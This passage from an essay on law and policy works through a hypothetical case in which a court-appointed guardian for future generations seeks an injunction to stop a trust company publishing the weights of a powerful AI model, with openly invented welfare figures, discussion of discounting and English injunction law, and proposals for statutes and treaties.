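Even if the trust is valid and her clients can be wronged, the guardian has to decide what they want. Climate cases offer her little help. *Litigating for the Future* (Koistinen 2025) found that some judges are more receptive than others to claims for future generations, and that it is often unclear who those generations are. Lawsuits differ in how far into the future their claims extend, and some don't clearly distinguish today's children from people not yet born. This matters in the Heron case because publication would help some of the guardian's clients and endanger others.

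The alternative to publishing Heron is a supervised service, in which the company runs it and can refuse requests. The experts agree on the following figures, which are invented for this example. Publication would bring good medical advice to poor countries sooner, giving people born in the next 50 years an average of half a year more healthy life. People born in the 75 years after that would have such advice either way, but publication would expose them to a 1% risk of a disaster that would shorten each of their lives by 20 years.

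| | Born in the first 50 years | Born in the next 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 6.5 billion | 9.75 billion |
| Expected effect of publication on each | Gains 0.5 years | Loses 0.2 years |
| Total effect | Gains 3.25 billion years | Loses 1.95 billion years |

If the guardian goes by expected welfare, she should drop the case, because publication has a net gain of 1.3 billion years. But that total excludes people born after the trust ends. If the danger continued after that, including people born in the next 50 years would make the gains and losses equal, and including anyone born later would make publication a net loss. The guardian's advice would therefore depend on a limit that Parliament set with family property in mind.

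The answer also depends on whether she discounts later lives, as economists commonly discount later costs. At 3% a year, a life lost a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a life lost today. In *An attack on the social discount rate*, Parfit (1981) argues that the usual reasons for discounting, such as uncertainty and the likelihood that later people will be richer, do not justify it. That seems right for a guardian. She can account for an uncertain danger by giving it a lower probability, without also reducing the value of the victim's life.

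**Minimum needs.** The guardian could argue instead that nobody should fall below a decent minimum, and a loss of 20 years would surely put people below it. This does not settle the case, because some people born in 2035 will also fall below the minimum if they cannot see a doctor. It also matters what the minimum includes, since Ekeli's basic needs do not include political freedom. John Rawls offers a better starting point. As Zwarthoed (2018) explains in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, Rawls holds that each generation must save until society can secure just institutions and basic liberties. A guardian who followed Rawls could object to a lasting tyranny even if it fed everyone.

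**Open options.** Brown Weiss argues that we have a duty to conserve options for later generations because we cannot predict what they will value. In the Heron case this favours the supervised service, since the company can still publish the weights next year but cannot withdraw them once they are out. But a supervised service leaves a great deal of power with one company, which may later be difficult to dislodge, and each year of delay loses 65 million years of healthy life on these figures.

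Waiting is worth that loss only if somebody learns something in the meantime. The 1% figure may combine two expert views, that the risk is 10% and that it is zero, with a one-in-ten chance that the first is right. Publishing now still has an expected benefit of 1.3 billion years. If a year of tests could show which view was right, the company would publish if the risk was zero and keep the supervised service if it was 10%. That would raise the expected benefit to about 2.9 billion years, even after the year's delay. If the tests could reveal nothing, the delay would only reduce the benefit.

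The guardian should therefore argue for keeping options open, but ask for a fixed delay and specify the tests she wants. She can use expected welfare to show that the wait is worthwhile. The minimum should act as a limit, so if the tests confirmed a 10% risk, no benefit to people born earlier could justify publication.

The guardian's clients would still have conflicting interests. After *Amchem*, it would be safer to appoint separate guardians for the two halves of the table, though interests also conflict within each half. Brown Weiss notes that climate change will leave some countries in any future generation much worse off than others, and free medical advice is likewise worth more where there are few doctors. A court cannot appoint a guardian for every country and decade, so a statute should specify which divisions matter. A reasonable minimum would be one guardian for people born within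 fifty years and another for everyone born later.

Weighting the guardians' votes by the number of people they represent would not work. The unborn people in the table already outnumber the living by about two to one, and a longer period would let their guardians outvote everyone now alive on every question. Zwarthoed mentions a veto as an alternative. A veto limited to irreversible decisions would leave the living free to decide most things.

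### Stopping the publication in time

The guardian has a few weeks before 1 December, and a full trial would take at least a year. She therefore needs an interim injunction, an order that stops the company from publishing until the trial ends. English judges usually follow *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975). They ask whether there is a serious question to try, whether money could compensate either side for a wrong decision now, and which decision would do less harm if it turned out to be wrong.

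The guardian's case for an injunction is stronger because publication cannot be undone. If the judge refuses the injunction, the company will publish and leave nothing for the trial to decide, whereas a mistaken injunction will last only until the trial. The company can fairly reply that patients who die during the delay cannot be compensated either. A judge would probably still grant the injunction if the guardian had a good legal claim and a credible report on the risk, but might insist on an early trial.

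She might then be unable to afford it. Anyone who seeks an interim injunction normally has to promise to pay the other side's losses if she fails at trial. If the delay forced the company to pay £2 million a week to hospitals that had hired staff and computers to run Heron, a guardian who lost after a year's injunction could owe £104 million. She would usually have to pay the company's legal costs as well. Her clients cannot contribute, and no sensible lawyer would take the job on those terms.

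Judges can waive or limit the promise, and they do not normally require one from a public authority enforcing the law. In a trust dispute they can also order the fund to pay a representative's costs. That would be the best solution here, because control of Heron is worth £80 billion. A statute should not leave this to each judge's discretion. It could require large AI developers to pay into a common fund that covers guardians' costs and any losses from an injunction. A judge would first have to decide that the guardian had an arguable case, since otherwise she could delay a useful model at no cost to herself.

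### Why money will not do afterwards

If the guardian loses and the disaster happens, compensation would be nearly worthless. Dividing £80 billion among the 9.75 billion victims would give each about £8, or 41 pence for every year of life lost, and even that assumes the company kept its value after giving away its main asset. The non-identity problem would also return, because courts usually try to put a claimant in the position she would have been in without the wrong, and without it Ruth would never have existed.

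A judge could instead try to recover the copies. People who receive trust property without paying for it generally have to give it back if the trustee had no right to part with it. The court does not need to know their names. In *Bloomsbury Publishing Group Limited v News Group Newspapers Ltd* (2003), J. K. Rowling and her publisher sued "person or persons unknown" after copies of an unpublished Harry Potter novel went missing and somebody offered one to the newspapers. The High Court was willing to make an order against people it could only describe. That may work for a few stolen books, but it would not work for a file that 50,000 people had downloaded, because any one of them could make another copy in minutes.

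A statute could therefore require ninety days' notice to the guardian before a developer released the weights of a powerful model, and forbid the release while her application was pending. It could also make directors personally liable to heavy penalties for ignoring the rule, since a fine on the company might come too late to matter. Compensation would still be useful for harms that people can survive and prove, such as fraud, and the statute could require the developer to insure against those.

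### Beyond one country's courts

Because the trust company is in England, the English court can forbid it to publish Heron anywhere in the world and punish its directors if they disobey. The court has much less power over an independent laboratory in another country that already holds a copy. The company might also use a power in the deed to move the trust abroad before anyone sued. The founders could have prevented most of these problems by requiring a court's consent to any move, and by allowing copies to leave the country only if the recipient agreed to obey English judgments.

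A government that controlled a model would be harder to sue. In the *Mattas* case, the testator's nephews argued that the trust was invalid partly because the trustee was a sovereign state with immunity from the courts (*Representation of Equiom Trust CI Limited* (2024)). A guardian who sued a foreign government in London would expect it to claim the same immunity.

She could not take her case to the International Court of Justice either, because only states can bring cases there. She would first have to persuade a government to sue, and that government would need its own legal basis for doing so. In 1995 New Zealand asked the court to examine France's planned nuclear tests in the Pacific. The court declined to hear the case because New Zealand was relying on a 1974 judgment about atmospheric tests, and France now planned to test underground. Brown Weiss recounts that Judge Weeramantry, who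 was in the minority, thought the court should act as a trustee of future generations' rights, as a national court does for an infant.

An injunction may also lose most of its value if another developer publishes a similar model. If that happened in June 2028, the guardian would have gained six months. That time could still be useful if governments used it to test Heron and prepare defences against its worst uses, but the English court could not extend it. Parliament could ban computing firms in Britain from running models whose publication a court had forbidden, but that would not affect computers elsewhere. The best remedy would be a treaty under which courts enforced one another's orders about weights, as they already enforce foreign arbitration awards. It could begin with the few countries where developers can train a model like Heron. Those countries would have to act before the first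 publication, because the finished weights would run on much smaller computers in countries that had never signed.
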